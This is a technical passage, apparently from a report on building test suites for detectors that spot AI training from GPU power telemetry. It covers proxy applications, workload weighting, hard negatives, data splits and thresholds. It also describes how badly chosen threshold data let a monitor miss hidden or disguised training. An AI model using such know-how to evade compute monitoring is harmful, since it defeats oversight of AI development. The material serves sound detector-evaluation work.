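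A follow-up, *Quantitative Performance Assessment of Proxy Apps and Parents* (Cook, Aaziz and colleagues, 2022), compared the same two pairs' running times on 4 to 64 V100s and found that neither proxy predicted its parent's speed. It tested two versions of SW4lite, one written with RAJA, a library for code that runs on several kinds of chip, and one in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

| Proxy and problem | Proxy's running time divided by its parent's |
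|---|---|
| ExaMiniMD, tantalum | 4.6 |
| ExaMiniMD, tungsten | 8.9–9.0 |
| SW4lite in RAJA, hill | 2.8–3.2 |
| SW4lite in RAJA, layered ground | 0.46–0.56 |
| SW4lite in CUDA, hill | 0.14–0.27 |
| SW4lite in CUDA, layered ground | 0.09–0.11 |

If a proxy and its parent take the same number of time steps, these ratios also apply to the length of each step. If a LAMMPS run took one step a second, the matching ExaMiniMD run would take one every 4.6 to 9 seconds, which is too slow for Kimpson and colleagues' band, so their detector might flag the parent but not the proxy. On the hill problem with four GPUs, the CUDA version of SW4lite was about 21 times as fast as the RAJA version, so the choice of version alone could move a proxy into or out of the band.

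Cook and colleagues also measured where the programs spent their time on CPUs. LAMMPS spent a third of its time in a routine that ExaMiniMD lacks. MiniVite spent 19% of its time on communication and Vite only 6%, although they are one of the closest pairs by angle. If the same were true on GPUs, miniVite's power draw would probably dip for a larger part of each cycle than Vite's.

### How problem size changes the comparison

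Proxies usually run on smaller problems than their parents do in production, which can make measurements less reliable. In McKinsey and colleagues' kernel tests, only 7 of 46 kernels gave stable measurements at 268 MB, compared with 38 at 1 GB. One reason is that a small problem can fit in the chip's fast cache, which is about 61 MB on the H100, while more of a larger problem's data has to come from main memory. But a problem can exceed the cache and still be too small for stable measurements, since 268 MB is more than four times the cache's size.

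One gigabyte is about an eightieth of an H100's memory, so testers can easily use problems of that size. But the power level or rhythm can still vary even when average rates are stable.

McKinsey and colleagues also tested whether they could use counters to recognise the same calculation in two programs. They used a kernel called LTIMES, which appears in both the RAJA Performance Suite and Kripke, a proxy for particle transport codes. On the H100, the two versions were 1.02 apart in standardised distance, and the nearest different kernel was 1.67 away. The method therefore matched the two versions correctly, although Kripke's ran 15% faster. Neither program is the production code that the other stands for, so the result does not show that Kripke resembles a production code.

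When many GPUs share a simulation, problem size also affects its rhythm. For a three-dimensional grid with *n* cells per GPU,

computation per step ∝ n

border exchange per step ∝ n^(2/3)

Suppose the parent code computes for 0.8 seconds per step and exchanges borders for 0.1 seconds. If a tester cuts the number of cells per GPU to an eighth, computation falls to 0.1 seconds and the exchange to 0.025. The share of time spent on the exchange rises from 11% to 20%, which could make the power cycle more pronounced. But the step rate also rises from 1.1 to 8 steps a second, far above the datacentre detector's band. A small run could therefore produce no false alarms even if the full-size run produced many.

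The input can also change which parts of a program run. Madhav (2026), in *Control-Flow Profiling for Workload Representativeness*, compared short and full-length inputs for programs in the SPEC CPU benchmarks. If *p*(*k*) is the share of execution in code block *k* under the full input, and *q*(*k*) the share under the short one, then

coverage = Σ p(k), over the blocks that both inputs reach

total variation distance = 1 − Σ min(p(k), q(k))

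For some programs, including a fluid simulation, the short input covered all of the full run's execution. For `729.abc`, a chip-design program, it covered only 48.8%. Another pair of inputs for `729.abc` had 99.99% coverage but a total variation distance of 86.2%, because the program ran the same code in very different proportions.

A short input that divides its time among phases differently from the full input could produce a very different false-positive rate. Suppose a detector flags half the windows in one phase of a simulation and none in the rest. If the full input spends 80% of its time in that phase, the false-positive rate is 40%. If the short input spends 10% of its time there, the rate is 5%.

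Madhav's method requires both runs to use the same compiled program, so it can compare a parent application's small and large inputs but not a proxy with its parent. Its published tests used only single-threaded CPU runs. Cook and colleagues did compare proxies with their parents, and found that changing the input had little effect on CPU counters for three pairs. They suspected that their inputs or applications were too similar. Their earlier small study of a code that refines its grid as it runs had found larger changes.

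### What proxies leave out

Matsuoka and colleagues argue that each proxy ties its users to one programming language, data layout and method of dividing the work. They also report complaints from computer manufacturers that a proxy can misrepresent bottlenecks when it is much smaller or simpler than the real workload. AMD suggested collecting data from production codes instead. Matsuoka and colleagues objected that this would preserve the biases of existing code and that frequent measurements could slow the machine. Neither objection matters much for false-positive tests, because a detector has to deal with existing code and an external power meter does not slow the chips.

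Proxies usually leave out several features of production runs. Each omission could make the measured false-positive rate too low or too high:

| Missing from the proxy | The measured rate is too low if... | The measured rate is too high if... |
|---|---|---|
| Reading input and writing results | The parent's regular pauses look like pauses between training steps | The parent's pauses interrupt a rhythm that would otherwise cause a flag |
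| Checkpoints (saved copies of the program's state) | The drop in power during a save looks like a weight update | GPUs sit idle during saves, and the detector rarely flags idle chips |
| Load imbalance | The sensor is on one GPU, which waits longer in each cycle for slower GPUs | The sensor is a building's meter, and GPUs that finish at different times blur the cycle |
| Phase changes | The alternation between phases causes the flags | The proxy contains only the phase that most resembles training |
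| Multi-day length | The unit is a run, because a longer run has more chances of a false alarm | The unit is a window, and the parent has long quiet periods that a short test never reaches |

Run length has the most predictable effect. In the earlier example of independent errors, a detector had a 94% chance of flagging a day-long non-training run at least once, but it would have only a 2% chance of flagging a ten-minute proxy run. A short run may also end before the GPU's temperature and clock speed settle, and Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses both.

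Adding output to a proxy isn't simple. Richards and colleagues studied Castro, an astrophysics code that refines its grid where more detail is needed. Castro wrote results in bursts, and the amount varied between processes. The storage proxy MACSio could imitate the growth in output over time, but not its distribution across processes and grid levels. Cook and colleagues then developed a more flexible program, RIOPA, which replaces the computation between outputs with a timed sleep. The sleep is reasonable for testing storage, but it would leave a GPU idle and make the program an easy negative for a training detector.

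### The missing experiment

The clearest test would be to run each proxy and its parent on the same machine and score both with the same detector. In the closest precedent, *Workflow Mini-Apps*, Kilic, Wang and colleagues (2024) built imitations of two scientific workflows. They compared the imitations with the originals on running time, CPU and GPU use, and input and output, and adjusted the imitations to match. They did not try to match memory use, which they considered too dependent on the program and the chip, or test a training detector.

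Their work also shows that a proxy may need a different label from its parent. Both original workflows train neural networks, but the imitations replace that training with matrix multiplications and data exchanges between processes. The imitations don't update any network's weights, so they are non-training even though their developers designed them to perform like training. They could be useful hard negatives, but they cannot stand in for the original workflows in the negative set.

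A direct comparison could work as follows:

1. Choose pairs that run on GPUs. ExaMiniMD with LAMMPS and SW4lite with SW4 are good candidates because their counters matched on CPUs but not on GPUs.
2. Run both programs on the same nodes, with the same physical problem, number of GPUs, power limits and sensors. Include a production-sized input for the parent.
3. Repeat each program several times in random order, and log the start and end of each phase, time step and checkpoint.
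4. Score all the recordings with one detector at a fixed threshold. Neither program should be in the data used to fit it.
5. Compare the share of windows flagged, the full distribution of scores, and the share of runs with at least one alarm.

Total variation distance would be useful in the last step because the distance between the parent's and proxy's score distributions is an upper limit on how much their per-window false-positive rates can differ at any threshold. A distance of 0.03, for example, would mean that the two rates differ by at most 3 percentage points in those recordings.

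Testers would also need to know how much the scores vary between repeated runs of the same program. Madhav checked this for three programs and found that repeats were never more than 0.0002 apart, while short and full inputs were at least 0.39 apart. GPU telemetry will probably vary more between runs. Measuring the parent's distance from an unrelated program would also help, because a proxy that is no closer than that is of little use as a substitute.

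If a proxy fails the comparison, testers can still include it under its own name, but they should not present its false-positive rate as the parent's. A pass applies only to the detector, GPU type and problem sizes tested. A laboratory with a restricted parent code could run the comparison itself and publish only the score distributions, much as Madhav's tools let companies share summary statistics without revealing their programs.

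## Choosing and weighting the mix of workloads

A test suite can serve two purposes that call for different workloads. To estimate how often a detector would raise false alarms at a particular computing centre, testers need a mix that resembles what the centre runs. To find where the detector fails, they need non-training workloads that resemble training, even if hardly anyone runs them. Pooling the two sets serves neither purpose well, because the training-like workloads distort the average false-positive rate and failures are harder to spot among the ordinary jobs.

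Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of the windows from each of nine codes and 30% of the windows from a tenth:

| Weight of the tenth code | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (all codes count equally) | 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 30% | 3.45% |
| 2% of node-hours | 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 30% | 1.09% |
| 40% of node-hours | 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 30% | 12.3% |

The equal-weight figure is three times the true rate for the centre that rarely runs the tenth code, and less than a third of the true rate for the centre that relies on that code. For someone looking for failures, the 30% matters more than any of the averages.

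### Estimating the average rate at a site

The standard method is stratified sampling. Testers sort the centre's jobs into strata, draw some workloads from each stratum and measure the detector's false-positive rate on them. If *Wₕ* is the share of the centre's usage in stratum *h*, and *Fₕ* is the rate measured there, then

FPR at the site = Σ Wₕ Fₕ

A random draw of 50 jobs from the centre's records would include only about one from a stratum with 2% of the jobs, whereas a stratified sample can include as many as the testers want. Stratifying also lets testers apply the results to another centre, or to the same centre a year later, by keeping the measured rates and changing the weights.

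For a fixed total number of workloads, the estimated false-positive rate is most precise when the number in each stratum is proportional to *WₕSₕ*, where *Wₕ* is the stratum's share of usage and *Sₕ* is the standard deviation of the false-positive rate between workloads in that stratum. If two strata have equal usage but *Sₕ* is five times as large in one of them, that one should get five times as many workloads. Testers don't know *Sₕ* beforehand, so they need a small pilot test to estimate it.

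Supercomputing centres have long chosen benchmarks in a similar way. *NERSC Workload Analysis* (Shalf, 2007) quotes a 1982 remark by Ingrid Bucher and Joanne Martin that benchmarks "are only useful insofar as they model the intended computational workload". For a purchase it planned in 2008, NERSC, the US centre that now runs the Perlmutter supercomputer, analysed its workload by scientific field, code and main algorithms to help select a small set of benchmarks (*NERSC-6 Workload Analysis and Benchmark Selection Process*).

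Algorithms make better strata than individual codes because there are so many codes. NERSC's *N10 Workload Analysis* found that 10 codes made up 50% of the centre's workload and 50 codes made up 84%, while more than 600 others shared the remaining 16%. NERSC then grouped the top 50 into a few families, such as density functional theory (a method for calculating how electrons behave in materials), climate and molecular dynamics. These shares appear to predate the Perlmutter supercomputer, because some jobs used as many as 9,688 nodes and Perlmutter has 4,864. Testers should therefore get newer figures.

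The 600 small codes can matter a great deal. If testers cover a share *c* of the usage and measure a rate *F* on it, the rate for the whole site lies between

cF and cF + (1 − c)

With 84% coverage and a measured false-positive rate of 1%, the site's rate could be anywhere from 0.84% to 16.84%. The upper end is unlikely, because the detector would have to flag every window from the untested codes. But testers can't rule out a much smaller problem with those codes unless they test some of them, and a random draw is the fairest way to choose which ones.

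### Jobs, node-hours and users

The weights depend on what testers count. Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads*, studied 118,276 GPU jobs that ran on Perlmutter in July 2024:

| Type of job | Share of jobs | Share of node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 78.3% | 12.2% |
| More than 12 hours | 2.6% | 27.1% |
| One node | 80.1% | 17.8% |
| More than 16 nodes | 2.3% | 38.3% |

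The last row is close to the invented example. If a detector flagged 30% of windows from jobs on more than 16 nodes and 0.5% of windows from all other jobs, its false-positive rate would be 1.2% when weighted by jobs and 11.8% when weighted by node-hours.

The weights should follow from the unit of the false-positive rate. A detector that reads each GPU separately classifies every GPU once per window, so GPU-hours are the natural weight for its rate per window. A detector that reads one meter for a whole job classifies the job once per window, however many GPUs it uses, so jobs should be weighted by running time. If an alarm leads to an investigation of a job, the regulator will want the share of jobs flagged, which counts each job equally. Weighting by users estimates how many people would be wrongly flagged.

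Even a very broad group's weight can differ depending on whether it is measured by users, jobs or GPU-hours. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who used AI coding agents made up 19.5% of users on a Harvard University cluster in July 2026, but accounted for 55.8% of submitted jobs and 42.7% of GPU-hours.

Counting jobs can also make the false-positive rate too low, because some jobs end before the detector can classify them. In the Harvard data, more than half of the jobs, with or without an agent, finished within five minutes, which is the length of one window for Kimpson and colleagues' datacentre detector. It would be better to leave such jobs out of the rate than to count them as "not flagged", and to report their share separately. That share may be different for GPU jobs alone, because the Harvard count includes jobs that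 used no GPU.

### What production machines run

Recent telemetry suggests that the average job on a scientific GPU machine looks little like AI training. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Austin et al., 2025) analysed 75,703 jobs that ran on NERSC's Perlmutter supercomputer in March 2025 and classed 81% of them as memory-bound. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross et al., 2025) covered all of 2024 on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. During jobs there, the four GPUs in a node together drew an average of about 400 watts out of a possible 1,600, and half of the 400 watts was idle power.

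A suite dominated by High-Performance Linpack (HPL) would represent such machines badly:

| | HPL | Production jobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU power | Probably near the limit until late in the run | About 25% of the limit on average (Polaris) |
| GPU activity | Nearly continuous | At most half of the running time in about 75% of jobs (Polaris) |
| Limiting factor | Arithmetic, for most of the run | Memory speed in 81% of jobs (Perlmutter, 2025) |
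| Scale | Usually the whole machine | One node in 85% of jobs (Perlmutter, 2025) |
| Arithmetic | 64-bit, on tensor cores where available | 64-bit without tensor cores in 44% of jobs, with them in 18% (Perlmutter, 2025) |

Even the compute-bound jobs on Perlmutter were unlike HPL. Cankur and colleagues measured temporal imbalance, which is 1 minus the ratio of a GPU's average activity to its peak activity. The median for compute-bound jobs was 0.89, so in the median job at least one GPU averaged only 11% of its peak activity.

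Whether a Linpack-heavy suite overstates or understates the false-positive rate depends on the detector. A detector that relies on high power would probably have a higher false-positive rate on the suite than in production. One that looks for a regular cycle in power might have a lower rate, because Linpack's power draw may be almost flat.

The 81% figure depends heavily on the method. *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, by Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues, studied the same machine in July 2024 and classed only 46% of samples as memory-bound. The comparable share of samples in Cankur and colleagues' data was 88%. Both teams divided the rate of arithmetic by the rate of memory traffic and compared the result with the ratio at which the GPU can sustain both at full speed. But Austin and colleagues combined all number formats, while Cankur and colleagues counted only ordinary 64-bit arithmetic,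 so a job in their data that mostly used tensor cores or 32-bit numbers could look memory-bound.

The definition probably explains part of the gap, since Austin and colleagues' figure for 64-bit arithmetic alone was 62%. They also discarded every sample with no floating-point activity to avoid a fault in the counters, including some that the other method may have classed as memory-bound. A tester who wants to match a suite to a site on this measure therefore has to compute it the same way for both.

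The averages also hide the jobs that matter most to a detector. For example, Oztop and colleagues describe a small subset of Perlmutter's VASP jobs as extremely power-intensive. Production telemetry is usually recorded only once every 5 to 15 seconds, which is too slow to show a cycle of about a second. It can be used to weight codes, job sizes and power levels, but it can't show what share of running time has a training-like rhythm.

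The workload mix also differs between sites. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that, in 10 days of records from a university GPU cluster, chemistry reserved 38.2% of GPU time, chemical and biological engineering 22.7%, and computer science 4.9%. However, the department is a poor guide to a job's label, because a chemist might be running a simulation or training a neural network.

For a rule with a compute threshold, testers also need to know how much small-scale training a site does. Cankur, in *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*, searched the submission commands of Perlmutter jobs from 2023 for words such as "pytorch" and "training". By this method, machine learning made up 2.62% of the jobs and about 14% of the GPU-hours (the sum of the values on Cankur's bar chart). If all of it was training below the threshold, Rahman and Tajdari's published results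 would imply that the rule has a false-positive rate of 5.6% weighted by jobs or 16.5% weighted by GPU-hours. These estimates are rough because keywords miss some machine-learning jobs, and one of the keywords was "inference", which can match jobs that aren't training.

### Selecting workloads in feature space

To find a detector's failures, testers can select workloads by their telemetry. Each recording becomes a point in feature space, with one dimension for each feature that the detector uses. Two recordings that lie close together look similar to the detector, whatever the programs do. The selection could work as follows:

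1. **Record the candidates.** Run a large pool of non-training workloads, plus a varied set of training workloads, with the same sensor and windows that the detector will use.
2. **Standardise the features.** Otherwise a feature measured in watts would outweigh one measured as a fraction.
3. **Reduce the dimensions.** Many features carry nearly the same information. On Perlmutter, for example, the correlation between a job's average GPU power and its average GPU temperature was 0.88. Principal component analysis replaces such features with a smaller number of uncorrelated combinations.
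4. **Cluster the non-training workloads.** From each cluster, choose the workload with the smallest total distance to the others, and also the one closest to any training recording.
5. **Look for gaps near training.** For each training recording *t*, calculate its distance to the nearest non-training recording *j*:

g(t) = minⱼ ‖z(t) − z(j)‖

Here *z* is a recording's position after step 3. If g(t) is much larger than the usual distance between neighbouring training recordings, the suite has no close test of that kind of training. Testers should then try to fill the gap, for example by changing a simulation's grid size, number format or number of GPUs. They may fail because no ordinary program behaves that way, or because they haven't found one that does. If real jobs at a computing centre fall into the gap, it is worth asking their owners what the jobs are.

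The principal component analysis in step 3 could discard the feature that separates training from a hard negative, because it keeps the combinations of features that vary most and that feature may vary very little. The brief dip in power during a weight update is a plausible example. Testers should check that the reduced features can still tell training from other work about as well as the full set, and keep more dimensions if they can't.

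A suite can match a site's workloads on average and still leave large gaps in coverage. Austin and colleagues compared Perlmutter's production work with the four NERSC-10 benchmarks that had mature GPU versions. In each set, the samples split almost evenly between memory-bound and compute-bound. But the production samples formed one broad peak, while the benchmark samples clustered in several narrow ones, partly because the team ran only the small version of each benchmark on a single node. One of the four, DeepCAM, is a training workload, so excluding it from the negative set would make coverage even sparser.

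**The Minos groups.** Jain and colleagues' *Minos* study from June 2026 is the closest published example of this kind of selection, although its purpose was to manage power. It grouped 18 workloads twice, once into the high-spike, low-spike and mixed power groups and once by performance. For performance, Jain and colleagues measured how heavily each program used the GPU's processors and its memory, gave longer kernels more weight, and divided the results into three clusters:

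| Performance group | Scientific and graph programs | AI workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-intensive | LAMMPS, M-PSDNS, one version of PageRank | OpenFold, some LLaMA2 inference |
| Memory-intensive | LSMS, MILC (smaller input), another version of PageRank | LLaMA2-7B training |
| Hybrid | LULESH, MILC (larger input) | ResNet-50 training, LLaMA3 inference |

Neither the power groups nor the performance groups match scientific domains. The high-spike power group includes programs for molecular dynamics, fluid shocks, materials and image generation. Two versions of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages, fell into different performance groups when given the same graph. MILC also changed performance groups when its input size changed.

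The two kinds of training in the table also fell into different performance clusters. Hard negatives can therefore lie near several regions of feature space, and a suite built around one typical training run would miss some of them. The clusters are not sharply separated, with a silhouette score of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Karimi, Maiterth and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale*, found that jobs in the same scientific domain on Frontier, a much larger machine, had similar patterns of GPU power. This is compatible with the finding in *Minos*, though the two seem to conflict. Jobs within a domain can resemble each other, perhaps because many users run the same few codes, and still resemble jobs from another domain. *Minos* included only one or two programs from most domains, so we can't tell from it how much programs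 within a domain usually vary.

Testers can therefore weight workloads by algorithm family, since a centre's records usually identify the code, and use feature space to check for gaps. Jain and colleagues also suggest a test of whether a collection is large enough. They predicted each workload's behaviour from its nearest neighbour and found that the errors grew with distance. They concluded that the collection needed more workloads when the cosine distance to the nearest neighbour exceeded 0.1. For a detector, testers could leave out each workload in turn and predict its false-positive rate from its nearest neighbour's. Poor predictions would mean that the suite is too sparse or that the features miss something the detector responds to.

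### A proposed suite

The suite below has a representative set of workloads for measuring the average false-positive rate and a separate set of hard negatives, which are non-training workloads that a detector is likely to mistake for training. A workload is a program with a particular input, so two inputs to LAMMPS count as two workloads. Each scientific stratum should generally have at least two programs, and each program should have a small input for one node and a large input for many nodes. Both sizes matter because most jobs are small but large jobs use most of the node-hours, and the same code can behave quite differently at the two sizes.

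| Stratum | Minimum workloads | Reason for including it and for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular dynamics | 6 | Widely used, with power levels close to training in some cases; three major codes |
| Electronic structure and chemistry | 8 | Heavy use at university and national centres; VASP alone varies widely in power |
| Lattice field theory | 4 | Few codes, but a strong effect of input size |
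| Fluid dynamics | 6 | Wide variation in how codes communicate |
| Climate and weather | 4 | Long runs with several phases; few full models run on GPUs |
| Plasma and fusion | 4 | A substantial part of NERSC's workload that most GPU test sets omit |
| Sparse solvers and graph analytics | 6 | Memory-bound work, with large differences between implementations |
| Dense linear algebra | 2 | Rare in production, so two sizes of HPL are enough |
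| AI inference | 8 | Prompt processing, text generation, a mixture and overnight batches, each with a small and a large model |
| Rendering, mining and data processing | 6 | Common at commercial sites; two programs of each type |
| Idle, failed and cancelled jobs | 3 | Common but easy, so testers should report them separately to avoid dilution |
| Random draw from all other codes | 10 | The only check on hundreds of small codes that nobody would pick by name |

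These minimums add up to 67 workloads. That is enough to reveal big differences within most strata, but many more are needed to show that a detector's error rate is low. If the detector's target is training above a threshold, the suite also needs a stratum of training runs below it. The four MLPerf HPC tasks and a few small language models are a reasonable start for that stratum.

Within a stratum, testers should weight the programs by usage if they know it and equally if they don't. They should set the weights of the strata before seeing the detector's results, for the same reason that they should fix the labels in advance.

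The hard-negative set needs at least 17 workloads:

| Hard negative | Minimum workloads | Resemblance to training |
|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP, with steps of about one second | 2 | Low-precision matrix multiplication |
| Turbulence codes on many nodes | 2 | Very large exchanges of data in every time step |
| Climate and fluid codes with time steps of 0.6 to 3 seconds | 3 | A cycle in the datacentre detector's band |
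| Molecular dynamics with neural-network forces | 2 | A backward pass through a network |
| Variational weather assimilation | 2 | Forward run, backward run and update |
| Full-waveform inversion | 2 | Gradients that GPUs add up before each update |
| Inference with prompt processing only | 2 | Dense arithmetic; one version of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector flagged all of it |
| Imitations of training that update no network | 2 | Built to perform like training |

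Testers should add any workload they find that resembles training and that the suite does not yet cover. They should report the false-positive rate of every hard negative and highlight the highest. An average over this set would mean little, because it would depend on how many hard cases the testers happened to find. If a workload belongs to both sets, as molecular dynamics with neural-network forces could, it should count towards the site's average only in proportion to its real usage.

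The hard-negative set also has to suit the sensor. A simulation that runs on one GPU may be a difficult case for an electrical current probe, but testing a building's meter properly would require a run on hundreds of GPUs. Testers who can't afford the large run should list it as untested rather than substitute a small one.

### One common suite or one for each site

A common suite lets regulators compare detectors. If two developers use different negative sets, nobody can tell whether the one with the lower false-positive rate has a better detector or an easier test. Sharing a suite also spreads the cost of obtaining codes, running them at scale and checking the labels, and it prevents a developer or an operator from choosing a mix of workloads that suits its own interests.

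However, no site runs the average mix. Chemistry dominates the university cluster above, while a commercial cloud might run mostly inference. A site-specific suite gives a false-positive rate more relevant to that site, and it can include restricted codes and unusual inputs that a public suite would have to omit. But each site would have to build and maintain its own suite, and an operator who wanted to avoid having a detector installed could fill the suite with workloads likely to trigger false positives.

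Testers can resolve most of this conflict by publishing a common suite's results for each workload, along with the workload's stratum. Each site can then apply its own weights to the same measured rates. Epidemiologists do much the same when they apply a country's death rates by age to a town with an older population. The site needs to disclose only each stratum's share of its usage, which reveals far less than its users' programs and data would. An auditor could check those shares against the job scheduler's records.

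This works only if a stratum's false-positive rate is about the same at the site as in the suite. The rate may differ if the site has newer GPUs, lower power limits or much larger inputs. A site should therefore run a few of its own workloads from its largest strata and from any stratum where the suite found a high rate. If the local results clearly differ from the suite's, the site needs its own measurements for that stratum.

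The weights will also need regular updates. A month of records can miss seasonal work, so a full year, as in the Polaris study, is safer. But an average over a year can be out of date if usage changes quickly. At Harvard, 32.7% of the jobs submitted by coding agents finished within a minute, compared with 9.3% of those submitted by people, so a centre's mix of jobs could change substantially within a year if agents become common there.

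## Held-out workloads, thresholds and confidence bounds

Even a well-chosen suite will understate the error rate if the developer used the same workloads to build the detector. Testers therefore need three separate sets of recordings for fitting the detector, setting its threshold and measuring its errors. How they divide the recordings determines what the measured rate means, and the number of workloads in the test set limits its precision.

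### Four ways to split the recordings

| Split by | What the detector may already have learned from | Question that the false-positive rate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Window | Other windows of the same run | How often does it flag the rest of a recording that helped to fit it? |
| Run | Other runs of the same program and input | How often does it flag a familiar program on another occasion? |
| Workload | Other programs | How often does it flag a program that its developer left out? |
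| Scientific domain | Programs from other fields only | How often does it flag work from a field that its developer overlooked? |

The first question has almost no practical use. A regulator will usually want the answer to the third, because users of a large computing centre run hundreds of codes and no developer can collect them all.

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model before the test. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. In one case, researchers wanted to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested their model on other samples from patients it had been trained on. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for machine learning in science, recommends keeping all samples from one patient in the same set. The equivalent for a detector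 test is keeping all samples from one workload together.

The same workload can appear under different names, as with the LTIMES kernel in the RAJA Performance Suite and Kripke. Testers should keep such duplicates on the same side of the train-test split, and do the same with proxy applications and their parent applications. Leakage can also occur before fitting starts, for example if a developer includes the test recordings when standardising or selecting features.

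Published detectors have been tested with several kinds of split. Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06% comes from a split by run, while Gargiulo and Kulp held out whole language models. Rahman and Tajdari also held out each of nine GPU models in turn, fitting their detector to the other eight. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine, higher than when they fitted and tested the detector on a single GPU model, probably because most of the programs had also run on the other eight GPUs. This test therefore provides good evidence about performance on new hardware but little about performance on new programs.

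A split by domain is the hardest test, but a suite has only about a dozen domains. Testers should therefore report the result for each domain and not treat the average as an estimate for domains outside the suite.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least partly unrepresentative data in 90% of them, and improper use of test data or other information unavailable in practice in 73%. They also warn against removing cases with uncertain labels from the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan describe an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Dropping variational weather assimilation or full-waveform inversion from a suite because their labels are debatable would similarly risk leaving out the hardest cases.

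Even a split by workload covers only programs the testers thought to collect. Kimpson cites Sommer and Paxson's 2010 paper on network intrusion, *Outside the Closed World*, for the point that unusual behaviour is hard to detect when permitted behaviour is open-ended. Scientific computing is open-ended in this sense because users write new codes and change old ones. Testers can partly allow for this by including codes they collected after the developer finished the detector.

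### Conditions to vary and record

A detector can also learn to recognize the conditions under which a workload was recorded instead of the type of work. Arp and colleagues showed this with Android malware detectors. One detector found 96.4% of the malware when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, but 84.6% when both kinds came from Google's store. The web address of Google's store was one of its five most useful signs of a harmless app.

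If a developer records all the training on one machine and all the simulations on another, a training detector could end up distinguishing the machines rather than the workloads. Testers should therefore record both kinds of work under the same range of conditions, in random order.

| Condition | Why it matters | What to vary or record |
|---|---|---|
| Chip generation | Rahman and Tajdari's detectors were often less than 50% accurate on datacentre GPUs when fitted to one consumer GPU | At least two generations, with exact model and driver |
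| Node count | More nodes usually mean more communication and, for a fixed problem, shorter time steps | One node and many nodes |
| Problem size | It changes memory use, power and the length of a time step | A small input and a production-sized one |
| Sampling rate | Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy ranged from 92% to 97% across nine rates | The rate of the sensor in actual use, and any filtering |
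| Power cap | A cap cuts off peaks in power and can lengthen time steps | No cap, and the centre's usual cap |
| Shared nodes | Two harmless programs that take turns on a GPU could create a cycle that neither has alone | Exclusive and shared use, with a log of the other jobs |
| Day of recording | At one threshold, Kimpson's monitor flagged 9% of idle windows on one day and 0.1% on the day before | At least three days, with temperatures |

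Testing every combination of conditions would take many runs, but some conditions need no extra runs. Testers can record at the highest sampling rate and reduce it afterwards, and the proposed suite of 67 workloads already includes different problem sizes and node counts. The other four conditions have two settings each, so testing all 16 combinations on the whole suite would take 1,072 runs. A fractional factorial design halves that number by using only eight combinations, chosen so that each setting appears in four of them. Testers can still separate the average effect of each condition from the joint effect of any two.

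### Why the threshold needs its own data

If a tester sets the threshold on the test windows, the measured false-positive rate is whatever the tester chose, no matter how good the detector is. Arp and colleagues list this as a common error. A random forest usually gives very low scores to the non-training examples it was fitted to, so a threshold set on those examples will be too low, and new workloads will cause more false alarms than intended.

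A separate threshold set avoids both problems, but it is still only a sample. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, derived how far the true rate is likely to stray from the target. If the threshold set has *n* windows, with *m* from each workload, and the target false-positive rate is α, then for a large number of workloads

variance of the true rate ≈ [α(1 − α) / n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

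Here ρ measures how strongly windows from the same workload tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the detector always flags either all of a workload's windows or none. The second bracket is the design effect. With a target of 5%, 50 workloads of 20 windows each and an assumed ρ of 0.4, the design effect is 8.6. The 1,000 windows then carry only as much information as 116 independent ones, and the true rate has a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points instead of the 0.7 it would have if all the windows were independent.

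Testers have to estimate ρ from the flags, because the correlation between the scores can be misleading. In Noonan's example from a reading-comprehension test, the scores for questions about the same paragraph had a correlation of −0.003, but the correlation was 0.064 when each score was reduced to whether it exceeded the 90th percentile.

**The wrong threshold data can blind a detector.** Kimpson set the threshold of the monitor for undeclared work at the score that 5% of the threshold windows exceeded. Kimpson then changed the recordings behind the monitor and tested each version on the same 188 bursts of hidden training:

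| Work used to fit the monitor | Work used to set the threshold | Threshold | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill and idle | Decode and idle | 0.629 | Detected all 188 bursts | One in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | Alarm already on at the start of 164 bursts | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode and idle | 0.786 | Missed all 188 bursts | None |

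In the last version, half of the threshold data came from an idle GPU. Idling was permitted, but it scored high because it was unlike anything in the data used to fit the monitor. This raised the threshold above the scores of the hidden training, so the monitor missed it. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms than the working one, so an inspector who compared only false alarms would have preferred it.

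Hard negatives could have the same effect on a conventional training detector. Suppose 10% of the windows used to set the threshold come from HPL-MxP, and they score higher than disguised training. With a target false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold would fall in the middle of the HPL-MxP scores, and the detector would miss the disguised training. Leaving out the hard negatives would restore recall, but the detector would then flag every HPL-MxP window. Testers cannot avoid this trade-off by choosing different threshold data, so they need to report both error rates.

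Very easy threshold data cause the opposite problem. Kimpson's version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier gave a score of exactly zero to 98.8% of the threshold windows, so the threshold was also zero. The classifier then flagged any window that its first forest labelled as AI if even one of the 500 trees in its second forest labelled it as training. A small change in ordinary work could have caused many more flags.

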